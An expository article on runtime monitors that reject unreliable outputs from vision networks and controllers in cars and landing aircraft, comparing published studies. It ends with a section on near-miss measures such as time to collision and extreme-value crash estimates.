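If a network trained on street scenes in clear weather recognises a pedestrian in fog, its output is correct even though the input is unfamiliar. Networks also make mistakes on images very like their training images. The table gives an example of each combination for the network trained in clear weather.

| | Correct output | Wrong output |
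|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | A woman crosses in daylight, and the network labels her a pedestrian | A man walks past a row of parked bicycles, an everyday scene in the training images, and the network labels him a cyclist |
| Unfamiliar input | A woman crosses in fog, and the network still labels her a pedestrian | A deer steps into the road, and the network labels it a cyclist |

A perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would reject both cases in the bottom row, and a perfect error detector would reject both cases in the right-hand column. The OOD detector would therefore discard a useful output by rejecting the woman in the fog, and let an error through by accepting the man by the bicycles. Only a change in appearance can produce an unfamiliar input with a correct output, like the woman in the fog, because an object of an unknown class, like the deer, always gets a wrong label.

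### Judging a monitor by the errors it stops

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a safety monitor exists to stop wrong outputs, so researchers should measure how many it stops. They define the model scope of a network f as the set of inputs on which it is right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

A network's scope is the set of inputs x for which it gives the correct answer, Ω(x). A perfect monitor rejects exactly the inputs outside this scope. Because the scope depends on the network, two networks with the same training data can need different monitors.

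Part of their argument is that "unfamiliar" has no clear boundary. They tested a network on CIFAR-10 photographs that they had brightened in steps. Its accuracy was 93.7% on the originals and fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as the brightness factor rose from 2 to 4. If a factor of 2 counts as out-of-distribution (OOD), a perfect OOD detector rejects about four correct outputs for every wrong one. If it doesn't, the detector accepts all of these images, although the network mislabels about a fifth of them. By contrast, a labelled test set can show whether a given output is wrong.

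They also simulated a perfect OOD detector, using the known origin of each test image, and counted the errors it would miss. The tests covered two network designs and 27 collections of unfamiliar images: new classes, altered photographs, and adversarial images, changed deliberately to cause mistakes. In the median test with new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors because they occurred on familiar images. It missed more errors in the tests with altered and adversarial images.

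The 7% depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose a network is wrong on 5% of 10,000 familiar images and on all 10,000 images of new classes. A perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of the 10,500 errors, or 95%. With only 100 images of new classes, it catches 100 of 600, or 17%. Unfamiliar objects are much rarer on a road than in a benchmark, so a perfect OOD detector could miss most of a car's errors.

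Guérin and colleagues found that six monitors ranked differently when scored on catching errors instead of unfamiliar images. One of them, Outside-the-Box, records the range of each feature on the training images and rejects anything outside it. It was clearly the most cautious of the six at catching errors, which the comparison on unfamiliar images did not show. Removing misclassified training images from its record raised the average share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of alarms that were justified.

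### When a correct answer is luck

However, a correct output on an unfamiliar input may be a lucky guess. A network that picks one of three labels at random is right a third of the time, and if a monitor is tested on whether it catches errors, rejecting any of those correct guesses counts as a false alarm. On the brightest photographs above, a monitor that rejected every image would raise 38 false alarms per 100 images, although no engineer would want to rely on a network that gets the other 62 wrong.

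*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) therefore defines the scope by how the network reached its output. An input is in scope only if the network's internal description of it contains the meaningful features on which the final stage relies. If those features are absent, the monitor discards the output, regardless of its apparent confidence. This definition excludes outputs that are correct only by luck, but it depends on someone having identified the right features. The monitor also discards a correct output if the network reached it in a sound way that nobody had identified.

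Guérin and colleagues also mention calling a set of images OOD when the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. This would account for lucky correct answers, since a correct answer from a set with 38% accuracy deserves little trust. But a monitor has to judge each image individually, and this definition applies only to sets.

Much of the disagreement disappears if the monitor's aim is to estimate the probability of an error. Suppose accepting a wrong output does 100 times as much harm as rejecting an output. Rejection is then worthwhile whenever the probability of an error exceeds 1%, and most of the rejected outputs will be correct. Many needless rejections therefore do not prove that a monitor is bad. They have to be weighed against the errors it catches, taking into account how much harm a needless rejection and an accepted error each do.

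### Three kinds of monitor

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) divides monitors into three kinds by what they detect.

| Monitor | What it looks for | What it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain (ODD) | Conditions outside those the developers specified | Position, speed, weather and similar data, often from other sensors |
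| Out-of-distribution (OOD) | Inputs unlike the training data | The input itself, or data recorded with it |
| Model scope | Signs that this network's output is wrong | The network's features and outputs |

Dario and colleagues use "OOD monitor" more narrowly than most papers, which would also apply the term to the energy score, the Mahalanobis distance and ViM. These methods read the network's logits or features. Dario and colleagues class them as model-scope monitors, because an odd feature can result either from an odd input or from the network misreading an ordinary one. "Input monitor" is a less confusing name for their OOD monitor.

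ODD and input monitors can reject an image before the network processes it, while a model-scope monitor has to wait for the network. An ODD monitor usually consists of written rules, such as a maximum distance from the runway, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods, whereas input and model-scope monitors learn their limits from data.

### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues built one simple monitor of each kind for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The images come from LARD, a public collection made with Google Earth Studio. Of the 12,212 synthetic images in its training set, the researchers kept the 7,868 that fall within the ODD. They used 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of five other runways for validation. Because the two sets share no runways, the network cannot score well by recognising one it has already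 seen. The main test has 2,212 synthetic images of 79 further runways.

The network was YOLOv5-n, a small, fast object detector that draws a box around each runway it finds. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box, divided by the total area the two cover, was at least 0.7. This threshold is stricter than the usual 0.5 because the aircraft would compute its position from the box. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway or drew an incorrect box.

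The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against a fixed approach cone. For example, the aircraft had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway along its track, with a roll of at most 10 degrees. The written ODD also required clear daylight, but the monitor could not check this because the data did not include the weather.

The input monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. It rejected an image if any of these was more extreme than in nearly all the training images.

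The model-scope monitor read the logits for each box the network drew. The researchers had collected the logits of correct detections in training, divided them into groups, and found the smallest range that contained each group. New logits outside these ranges triggered an alarm.

The experiment used three measures from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022), in a simplified form for n separate images:

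safety gain = (wrong outputs rejected) / n

residual hazard = (wrong outputs accepted) / n

availability cost = (correct outputs rejected) / n

The first two measures add up to the network's error rate. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same three measures for a driving monitor. The last column of the table below, calculated from the published figures, shows the safety gain of a monitor that rejects the same number of images at random.

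| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Safety gain at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 0% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| Input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 3.9% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 8.2% |

Without a monitor, the network makes an error on 20.2% of the images. All three monitors together reduce this to 10.5%, but they also reject correct outputs on 31.1% of the images. They reject about three correct outputs for each error they catch, and 39% of all the network's correct outputs.

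The ODD and input monitors catch barely more errors than random rejection would. Only the model-scope monitor clearly does better, catching errors at nearly twice the rate of chance. Even with all three monitors, 17.7% of the accepted outputs are wrong, down from 20.2%, so most of the fall in residual hazard comes from using fewer outputs rather than choosing better ones.

Dario and colleagues cite the nearly additive safety gains as evidence that the three monitors complement one another. This is weak evidence, because three monitors that rejected images at random would also catch mostly different errors. The ODD monitor also isn't designed to predict errors. The developers never promised that the system would work outside the approach cone, so rejecting a correct output there counts against the monitor only under this scoring method.

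The error rate of 20.2% is slightly uncertain. The paper reports that the network found 78.1% of the runways, and each image contains exactly one runway, so at least 21.9% of the images should count as errors. The difference is too small to affect the comparison between monitors.

### Adding noise, fog and blur

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues degraded the same 2,212 images in five ways, each at three levels of severity. They did not use the ODD monitor, because the aircraft's recorded position was unchanged. The table shows some of the results, with safety gain and availability cost as shares of all images.

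| Degradation | Errors without a monitor | Input monitor: errors caught | Input monitor: correct outputs rejected | Model-scope monitor: errors caught | Model-scope monitor: correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, mild | 31.9% | 31.9% | 67.9% | 3.9% | 11.4% |
| Gaussian noise, severe | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Fog, severe | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
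| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |

With mild Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel by a small random amount, the input monitor catches every error because it rejects 99.8% of the images, even though the network is still right on about two thirds of them. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because corrupted images should be rare. Rejecting nearly every image makes more sense with severe noise, since four in five outputs are wrong.

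Under medium frosted blur, the network makes nearly twice as many errors as on clean images, but the input monitor rejects only 19.4% of the images. Presumably this blur changes the four measured properties very little. An input monitor can only detect changes in the properties it measures, which may not be the changes that cause errors.

The model-scope monitor performs poorly on noisy images. Under severe noise it rejects 46% of the correct outputs but only 6% of the wrong ones, so an alarm is evidence that the output is correct. One possible reason is that the network often draws no box on a noisy image. The monitor reads the logits of boxes, so it may have nothing to check when the network misses a runway completely.

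Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many correct outputs to be used in safety-critical systems. They chose simple monitors to illustrate the three kinds, so better ones may well exist. The images were also synthetic and tested one at a time, whereas a real approach produces a sequence of images, and rejecting one of them may not matter.

### Predicting that a detector has missed someone

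A monitor can catch missed objects more directly if it learns from examples of them. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor called KGFP to predict whether an object detector has missed anyone in an image. The detector was YOLOv8l, a larger relative of the network in the runway experiment. The examples came from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators had marked every person. The researchers labelled an image "unsafe" if the detector missed anyone and "safe" otherwise.

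KGFP compares the detector's features with those of a second network, DINO, which learned general image features without labels. It converts each set of features into a list of 64 numbers, a and b, and computes their cosine similarity:

s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The similarity s is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Training pushes s up for safe images and down for unsafe ones. Two random directions in 64 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so s should be low if an unusual image makes the output of either network meaningless. The monitor accepts an image only if s exceeds 0.843, a threshold set on validation images to reject 5% of the safe ones.

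The table shows the share of people that the detector found in the accepted images. The last column gives the average over six collections that show people in unusual ways, such as in cartoons, sketches, tattoos and bad weather.

| Monitor | Ordinary photographs | Bad weather | Average of six unusual collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 66.1% | 29.1% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 65.1% | 68.3% | 32.8% |
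| ViM | 65.5% | 67.3% | 32.4% |
| DINO features alone, trained on the same labels | 69.1% | 65.2% | 30.0% |
| KGFP | 84.5% | 71.4% | 34.2% |

On ordinary photographs, the OOD scores are barely better than chance at telling unsafe images from safe ones. Their AUROC is between 52% and 54%, compared with 93% for KGFP. A crowded street with a half-hidden person is a familiar scene, so a measure of unfamiliarity is unlikely to flag it.

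The comparison favours KGFP because it was trained on labelled failures, while the OOD scores used only safe images. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge this and tested a conventional network trained on both sets of features with the same labels. That network reached 83.7%, so the cosine similarity adds only 0.8 percentage points. Most of the gain comes from the failure labels and from combining the two networks.

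The gain mostly disappears when the images come from new visual domains. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of about 85% for both ordinary photographs and new domains, but its results average only 34.2% on the new domains. On sketches, nearest-neighbour distance and ViM both did better than KGFP. Learning from past failures therefore helps most with the kinds of failure that developers have already collected, whereas an input monitor helps most with unfamiliar input.

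KGFP does not find the people the detector missed, either. The rise from 64.3% to 84.5% comes from setting aside the images in which the detector did badly, but a car still has to respond to what is on the street in those images. The car also has to run DINO alongside the detector, and the researchers have not yet studied the delay this causes.

### Monitoring the safety property itself

A wrong output does not always lead to danger. Ferreira and colleagues point out that mistaking a tree for a street lamp may not change what a car does. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, therefore monitor whether the vehicle is about to break a safety rule, rather than monitoring the input or the output.

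Lin and colleagues' first example is a simulated cart that balances a pole. The rule is that the pole must stay within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre for 20 time steps. They varied the gravity and the length and mass of the pole. For many settings, the resulting movements were very improbable under the training distribution, but the controller still kept the pole up, so an OOD alarm would have interrupted a working system.

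To measure how close a system is to breaking a rule, they use a robustness value from signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time. For a car that must stay more than c metres from every obstacle, the value is

ρ = (smallest distance to any obstacle over the next five steps) − c

A positive value means the car keeps to the rule. Suppose c is 0.3 m and a network predicts distances to the nearest wall of 0.90, 0.72, 0.58, 0.46 and 0.40 m. Then ρ is 0.10 m, and the car seems safe.

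But the prediction may be too optimistic, so the monitor raises an alarm whenever ρ is below a margin C, which it sets from recent prediction errors. If 90% of recent predictions overestimated the clearance by at most 0.15 m, C is 0.15 m and the predicted clearance of 0.10 m triggers an alarm.

With a fixed record of errors, the margin would be too small after conditions change. The monitor therefore adjusts the error rate δ(t) that it uses to choose C:

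δ(t+1) = δ(t) + 0.005 × (0.1 − e(t))

Here e(t) is 1 if the latest prediction was wrong by more than the margin and 0 otherwise. An error lowers δ by 0.0045, which widens the margin, and a success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes balance one error, so the long-run error rate settles at 10%, regardless of how the inputs are distributed. This method is called adaptive conformal prediction. Unlike the conformal p-values used for anomaly detection, it does not require the new data to be exchangeable with the old.

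Under the guarantee, the error rate after T steps can still be as high as 10% plus 21/T, which is 20.5% for a run of 200 steps. This rate is also an average over time, so the permitted errors could all occur in the moments before a crash. Lin and colleagues found sudden drops in performance at places such as sharp corners.

Wider margins cause more false alarms. To reduce them, the monitor saves the movements it predicted badly, trains additional prediction networks on them, and switches to whichever network best fits the current movement. The researchers tested this on two simulated cars. One was a small car in a corridor 1.5 m wide, with some of its lidar readings missing or noisy. The other was a racing car that had trained with one other vehicle on the track and faced up to five in the test.

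| Test | Monitor | Violations predicted | Alarms that were correct | Average warning, in steps (maximum 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small car, 5 of 21 lidar rays missing | Prediction alone | 48% | 100% | 2.9 |
| | With adaptive margin | 56% | 92% | 3.1 |
| | With margin and retraining | 94% | 76% | 4.8 |
| Small car, strong lidar noise | Prediction alone | 79% | 97% | 4.0 |
| | With adaptive margin | 96% | 61% | 4.8 |
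| | With margin and retraining | 98% | 79% | 4.9 |
| Racing car, up to 5 other vehicles | Prediction alone | 82% | 71% | 4.2 |
| | With adaptive margin | 97% | 54% | 4.9 |
| | With margin and retraining | 98% | 59% | 4.9 |

The full monitor predicts at least 94% of violations in these tests, but 41% of its alarms for the racing car are false. The retraining also needs data from the changed conditions, so the 94% for missing lidar rays applies only to a car that has already driven with that fault. The first time the fault occurs, the figure would be closer to 56%. Lin and colleagues compared their monitor with other ways of setting the margin, but not with an OOD detector, so the car tests don't show how much better it is than the approach they criticise.

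The main limitation is the assumption that the monitor receives the exact positions of the car and every obstacle. A real car gets these positions from its sensors and perception networks, which the other monitors have to check. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the smallest distance is calculated without her, and ρ can stay well above zero until the car hits her. Monitoring the safety property reduces false alarms about unfamiliar but harmless input, but it can't replace a check on perception.

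### What happens after an alarm

An alarm makes a system safer only if the system has a safe way to respond. The mildest response is to reject the output and continue with the last reliable estimate. This works for a frame or two, but the estimate soon becomes outdated. At 20 m/s, a car that ignores its camera for half a second travels 10 m.

Ferreira and colleagues describe ways to replace the rejected output. If the monitor identifies the cause, the system can remove fog or noise from the image, or switch to a backup sensor. If the network can't distinguish a car from a truck, the system can use the broader label "vehicle", which may be enough to keep a safe distance. These methods don't help if the object belongs to a class the network never learned.

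The system can also switch to a simpler controller that does not use the suspect network. Engineers do this with robots whose state they can measure directly. But for a car or drone that depends on a camera, the simpler controller usually needs the same information about the surroundings that the network failed to provide. Slowing down is often a good compromise, because it lets the sensors capture more frames and shortens the braking distance.

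A person who is handed control may not be ready to take it. If a driver needs five seconds to understand the situation, a car at 100 km/h covers 139 m in that time. A driverless car can ask a remote assistant for help, but this also takes time. Handover therefore works better with an ODD monitor that detects fog some distance ahead than with a model-scope monitor that reacts to an object already in the road.

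Ferreira and colleagues warn that emergency braking can be dangerous on a motorway. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 30 m apart. If the front car brakes hard and the driver behind brakes equally hard 1.5 seconds later, the second car travels 45 m before it begins to slow, and hits the first. Stopping can also leave a car in a tunnel, on a level crossing or in the path of an ambulance. An aircraft can't stop in the air. At 70 m/s, an alarm 3 nautical miles from the runway leaves 79 seconds to use other instruments or abandon the landing, while an alarm at 0.08 nautical miles leaves about two seconds.

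Under the simple formulas in the runway experiment, every rejection counts as safe. In the general definition by Guerin and colleagues, safety gain is the hazard without the monitor minus the hazard with it, including any hazard created by the monitor's response, so it can be negative. Suppose a car makes 10 dangerous errors in 1,000 situations, each doing one unit of harm, and a monitor stops the car for 8 of them and for 100 correct outputs. If stopping is harmless, the monitor prevents 8 units of harm. If each stop on a motorway does a tenth as much harm as an error, the 108 stops cause 10.8 units, and the car would be safer without the monitor. On a quiet street, where a stop might do a hundredth as much harm as an error, the same monitor would still reduce harm by about 6.9 units.

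## Near miss: definition and measurement

Developers need examples of danger to test a monitor, and crashes are too rare to provide many. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (Anis, Zhou and Lord, 2025) reports 1.26 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles on US roads in 2023. At that rate, a test fleet would average about 0.13 deaths in 10 million miles, so driving that distance without a death is almost no evidence that a fleet is safer than the average American driver. Near misses are more common. The 100-Car study, which recorded ordinary driving in the United States in the early 2000s, collected 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes.

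### What would have had to change

A near miss is an event that caused no harm but would have if the timing or someone's action had been slightly different. Because that harm did not happen, nobody can observe it directly, and someone has to decide which differences count as slight.

Suppose two cars approach each other on a narrow road, each at 15 m/s, and pass with a metre between them, as both drivers intended. If one car had turned 2.3 degrees towards the other when they were 60 m apart, they would have collided two seconds later. Taken literally, the definition would count this as a near miss, and most drivers would have dozens a day. "Small" must therefore mean a change that could easily have gone uncorrected. Both drivers were watching the gap, and either would have corrected such a drift in time. If one of them had been looking at a phone, drifted, and returned to the lane only by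 luck, passing with the same one-metre gap would have been a near miss.

Suppose an automated car runs a red light with nobody within 200 m. This is a rule violation, and the car's developers should want to know about it, but it is not a near miss because nobody would have been hurt if the car had arrived a few seconds earlier or later. If a cyclist had left the crossing one second before the car reached it, the same violation would also have been a near miss. A near miss can also occur without any violation or mistake by the car, for example when a child runs out from behind a van and jumps back out of the car's way.

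A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a branch that hides a traffic light. It can last for months and cause many near misses or none. Near misses are often anomalies, but at a badly designed junction they can be routine, and a monitor trained on data from that junction would treat them as normal.

The definition also covers cases without moving objects. If an AI system recommends ten times the correct dose and a pharmacist stops the order, whether this counts as a near miss depends on how many checks were left. It was a near miss if the pharmacist was the last person to read the order, but the case for calling it one is weaker if three more people would have checked it.

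Traffic engineers often count "conflicts", which differ slightly from near misses. *A unified probabilistic approach to traffic conflict detection* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition from 1977, under which road users are in conflict if they are so close that they risk colliding "if their movements remain unchanged". This definition considers only what would happen without evasive action. If a cyclist clears a car's path 0.3 seconds before the car arrives, and neither of them brakes or swerves, their unchanged movements lead to no collision, but the event is still a near miss by the broader definition.

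### Time to collision, required braking and post-encroachment time

A surrogate safety measure is a number computed from movements and used as a proxy for crash risk when no crash occurs. Each measure replaces the vague "small change" with a specific one that a computer can evaluate.

Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two road users would touch if both kept their present speed and direction. For a car behind another in the same lane, it is the gap divided by the closing speed:

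TTC = gap / closing speed

A car at 20 m/s that is 24 m behind one at 12 m/s closes the gap at 8 m/s, so its TTC is 3.0 seconds. The required braking, which engineers call the deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC), is the constant braking that would remove the closing speed just as the gap runs out:

DRAC = (closing speed)² / (2 × gap)

Here it is 64/48, or 1.33 m/s², which is gentle braking. The next table compares this car with two others.

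| Situation | TTC | Required braking |
|---|---|---|
| 24 m gap, closing at 8 m/s | 3.0 s | 1.33 m/s² |
| Queue of traffic: 2.4 m gap, closing at 0.8 m/s | 3.0 s | 0.13 m/s² |
| Motorway: 5 m gap, both cars at 30 m/s | infinite | 0 |

The first two cars have the same TTC, although the driver in the queue needs to brake only a tenth as hard. The third car is in the most danger, but neither measure shows it because the gap is not closing yet. If the car in front brakes at 5 m/s² and the driver behind brakes equally hard one second later, the cars collide half a second after that.

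Post-encroachment time (PET) applies to paths that cross. It is the time between one road user leaving the area where the paths overlap and the other entering it. If a cyclist leaves the area at 4.2 seconds and a car enters it at 5.0 seconds, PET is 0.8 seconds. Anis, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* that PET needs no assumption about speed or direction, because it uses only what happened. This also means that it can't be calculated until the danger is over, so it can't serve as a warning. PET can also miss an emergency. If the car brakes hard, stops a metre short of the cyclist and enters the area four seconds after she has left, PET is 4 seconds, which suggests a safe encounter.

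All these measures need a threshold, and the right one depends on the setting. Jiao and colleagues point out that a TTC of 3 seconds can be dangerous on a motorway but ordinary for a car slowing down at an urban junction, and that a PET of 2 seconds is common among cyclists. Researchers often count only events with a TTC of at most 1.5 seconds, but a threshold of 4.2 seconds worked best in a test by Jiao and colleagues. The number of near misses counted on a road therefore depends heavily on the threshold researchers choose.

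### When speeds and directions change

The constant-speed assumption is least accurate in the emergencies that matter most. Suppose the leading car in the first example is braking at 4 m/s². The formula still gives a TTC of 3.0 seconds, but if the driver behind does nothing, the cars collide after 2.0 seconds. The estimate of required braking, 1.33 m/s², is also far too low. The leading car will stop after another 18 m, so the car behind has 42 m in which to stop from 20 m/s, which requires 4.8 m/s².

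TTC can also mislead when it ignores direction. If a program divides the distance between the two cars on the narrow road by their closing speed, the TTC is 60/30 = 2.0 seconds, and every oncoming car triggers an alarm. Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, avoid this with a two-dimensional version. It draws a line from each corner of one car in the direction of the relative velocity and checks whether the line hits the other car's outline. For the planned pass no line does, so TTC is infinite. But if one car drifts by 2.3 degrees, a line hits and TTC drops at once from infinity to 2 seconds, with no intermediate warning while the cars are only slightly off course.

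Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* that methods based on TTC treat risk as a one-dimensional closing problem, although road users can move in two dimensions to avoid a collision. As their title indicates, they would measure the acceleration that road users jointly need to avoid one. Like required braking, this measure separates the slow queue from the fast approach, but it also accounts for swerving.

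### From near misses to a crash probability

Engineers want to know how many crashes to expect from a given number of near misses. Extreme value theory can provide an estimate without any crash data. Hydrologists use the same mathematics to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels.

The analyst divides the recording into blocks, finds the lowest TTC in each, and puts a minus sign in front of it. Larger values are then worse, and a value of zero means contact. For long enough blocks of independent observations, theory says that such maxima approximately follow the generalised extreme value distribution:

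G(x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

The location μ is the typical level of a block's worst moment, the scale σ measures how much that level varies between blocks, and the shape ξ determines how quickly the probability falls towards the extremes. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/σ)). The estimated probability of a crash in one block is 1 − G(0).

Suppose μ is −2.0 and σ is 0.4, so that the lowest TTC in a typical block is about 2 seconds. Zero is then 5σ above μ. With ξ = −0.1, the bracket is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, its tenth power is 0.00098, and the crash probability is about 0.1%. The table repeats the calculation for other values of ξ.

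| Shape ξ | Blocks with a TTC below 1.2 s | Blocks with a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.9% | 1.7% |
| 0 | 12.7% | 0.67% |
| −0.1 | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| −0.2 | 7.5% | 0 |

The four curves are fairly similar in the range where an analyst has data, but at zero they give anywhere from 17 crashes per 1,000 blocks to none. A negative shape parameter ξ gives the distribution an upper limit of μ − σ/ξ. For ξ = −0.2 that limit is zero, so the fitted model gives a crash zero probability.

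Data rarely determine the shape parameter ξ precisely enough to choose between these rows. With 100 blocks, the standard error of ξ is about 0.07, so an estimate of −0.1 is compatible with values from about −0.24 to 0.04. Even if μ and σ were known exactly, that range would include values of ξ that make a crash impossible and values that give it a probability of about 1%.

If the blocks in this example were consecutive 20-second periods, a crash probability of 0.67% would mean a crash every 50 minutes on average. The probability on an actual road must be thousands of times lower, which makes it harder to estimate because the estimate depends on a part of the curve even further from the data.

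### The Miami corridor

In their 2025 study, Anis and colleagues applied this method to 28 sites along Biscayne Boulevard in Miami. They used Argoverse-2, a public dataset that automated test cars recorded in 2021, in 11-second scenes with ten positions per second. For each pair of vehicles, the program projected both forward as rectangles of the correct size, holding acceleration and steering angle constant, and calculated when they would first touch. It did the same for each vehicle and the kerb or median, which most such studies leave out.

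The researchers then fitted an extreme value distribution whose location and scale varied with the road layout and with quantities such as relative speed and distance. The sites shared some parameters, so estimates for a site with few events could use data from the others. AUROC was 89% for near misses between vehicles on stretches of road and 82% at intersections. For near misses with kerbs and medians it was 79% and 75%.

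Anis and colleagues describe these figures as a model-based measure of risk extrapolated from near misses, not as a prediction of observed crashes. Argoverse-2 was designed to include more unusual interactions than normal traffic, and the researchers removed its quiet scenes, so the estimates do not apply to an average hour on the boulevard. They also removed pedestrians and cyclists.

The contact test, as described, flags two vehicles only when a corner of one comes very close to a corner of the other. When a car drives into the middle of another car's door, no two corners come together, so the test could miss one of the most dangerous kinds of collision at an intersection.

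### Checking the estimates against police records

The Leeds study by Liu and colleagues compared such estimates with actual crashes. They simulated traffic at five junctions with traffic lights, where police had recorded a total of 17 crashes between vehicles from 2021 to 2023. They used two simulators, one that moved cars by fixed rules and one that used a neural network trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic from 19 countries. Each simulator ran five simulated hours per junction.

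The rule-based simulator gave no usable estimates. Its predictions were zero or mathematically invalid, probably because the researchers had not calibrated it to these junctions. The next table shows the learned simulator's predicted crashes per year for four of the junctions.

| Junction | Recorded, with 95% interval | Predicted, each run fitted separately | Predicted, runs pooled | Crashes in the simulation, scaled to a year |
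|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1.00 (0.21–2.92) | 1.79 | 0.01 | 0 |
| c | 0.67 (0.08–2.41) | 0.24 | 0.00 | 1,752 |
| d | 2.67 (1.15–5.25) | 4.25 | 2.11 | 47,304 |
| e | 0.33 (0.01–1.86) | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0 |

When the researchers fitted each simulated hour separately and averaged the results, the predictions for all five junctions fell within the intervals. When they pooled the hours before fitting, three of the five predictions did. Both sets of predictions come from the same simulated traffic, but they differ by a factor of 179 for junction b. The fitted shape also varied widely between repetitions of the same hour, ranging from −0.42 to −0.04 at junction c.

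Five out of five is weaker evidence than it seems, because the intervals are wide. Guessing 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would also have scored five out of five. Guessing 1 would have given an average error of 0.53, lower than either set of predictions (0.61 and 0.56). The method did correctly identify junction d as the most dangerous, which a single guess for all junctions cannot do.

The conversion to yearly crashes is also questionable. Liu and colleagues simulated the morning rush hour and scaled it up to all 8,760 hours of the year, which should make the predictions too high. But the distribution they fitted describes a single conflict, and their published formula has no term for the number of conflicts in an hour, which would make the predictions too low. The predictions may agree with police records partly because these errors cancel.

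The last column shows why a developer cannot rely on simulated crash counts alone. At junction d the learned cars crashed 27 times in five hours. Their training data contained many near misses but hardly any crashes, so the network had little chance to learn how people crash or how they avoid a crash at the last moment.

This evidence comes from human driving and may not apply to automated cars, because the link between near misses and crashes depends on how often the driver keeps a dangerous situation from becoming a crash. Suppose system A has 1,000 near misses per million kilometres, and one dangerous situation in 1,000 ends in a crash. System B has 100 near misses over the same distance, but one dangerous situation in 50 ends in a crash. B has a tenth of the near misses but twice as many crashes. A car that drives smoothly but occasionally fails to detect a person could resemble B. Near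 misses are therefore better suited to comparing two junctions with the same drivers than to comparing two driving systems.

### Learning what counts as too close

Instead of fixing one threshold for every road, a program can learn how close road users normally come in each situation. In the method by Jiao and colleagues, the situation includes the speeds, the vehicles' lengths and the direction from one vehicle to the other. For each situation, the program estimates the distribution of distances s between vehicles, which it assumes to be lognormal. F(s) is the share of similar interactions with a smaller distance. The program then computes the conflict intensity:

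n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − F(s))

A higher n means that such a short distance is rarer. Suppose the typical distance in fast traffic is 20 m, and the logarithm of the distance has a standard deviation of 0.5. At 8 m, F is 3.3% and n is about 20. In slower traffic with a typical distance of 10 m, the same 8 m gives an F of 33% and an n of less than 2. The best threshold for n in the test was 17, so the program raises an alarm when the distance is among roughly the smallest 4% for its situation. In this example, 8 m triggers an alarm only in the fast traffic.

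Jiao and colleagues trained the program on lane changes filmed by drones over German motorways. They tested it on 66 near-crashes from the 100-Car study. They counted an alarm in the three seconds before the closest approach as a detection, and one in the first three seconds of the recording as false.

| Measure | Near-crashes detected (of 66) | False alarms (of 66) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned measure | 63 | 3 |
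| Time to collision | 62 | 0 |
| Required braking | 61 | 5 |
| Proportion of stopping distance | 38 | 17 |

The fourth measure divides the gap by the following car's stopping distance, so it ignores the speed of the car in front and flags much ordinary driving. The learned measure transferred well to another country and decade, but it did not beat TTC. It detected one more near-crash and raised three more false alarms. Most of these events were cars closing in on the car ahead, the situation TTC was designed for. The researchers also chose every threshold on the same 66 events, so all four measures would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

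The researchers expected the learned measure to have a larger advantage over time-to-collision (TTC) for lane changes. Among 13,364 lane changes on the German motorways, at least one of the two measures flagged 750 conflicts. Both flagged 67, TTC alone flagged 18, and the learned measure alone flagged 665. Nobody had labelled these lane changes, so the 665 could be false alarms or dangers that TTC misses.

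The learned measure is in effect an anomaly detector for distance. Like every statistical record, it treats common behaviour as normal, so it will not flag drivers for following too closely on a motorway where everyone does.

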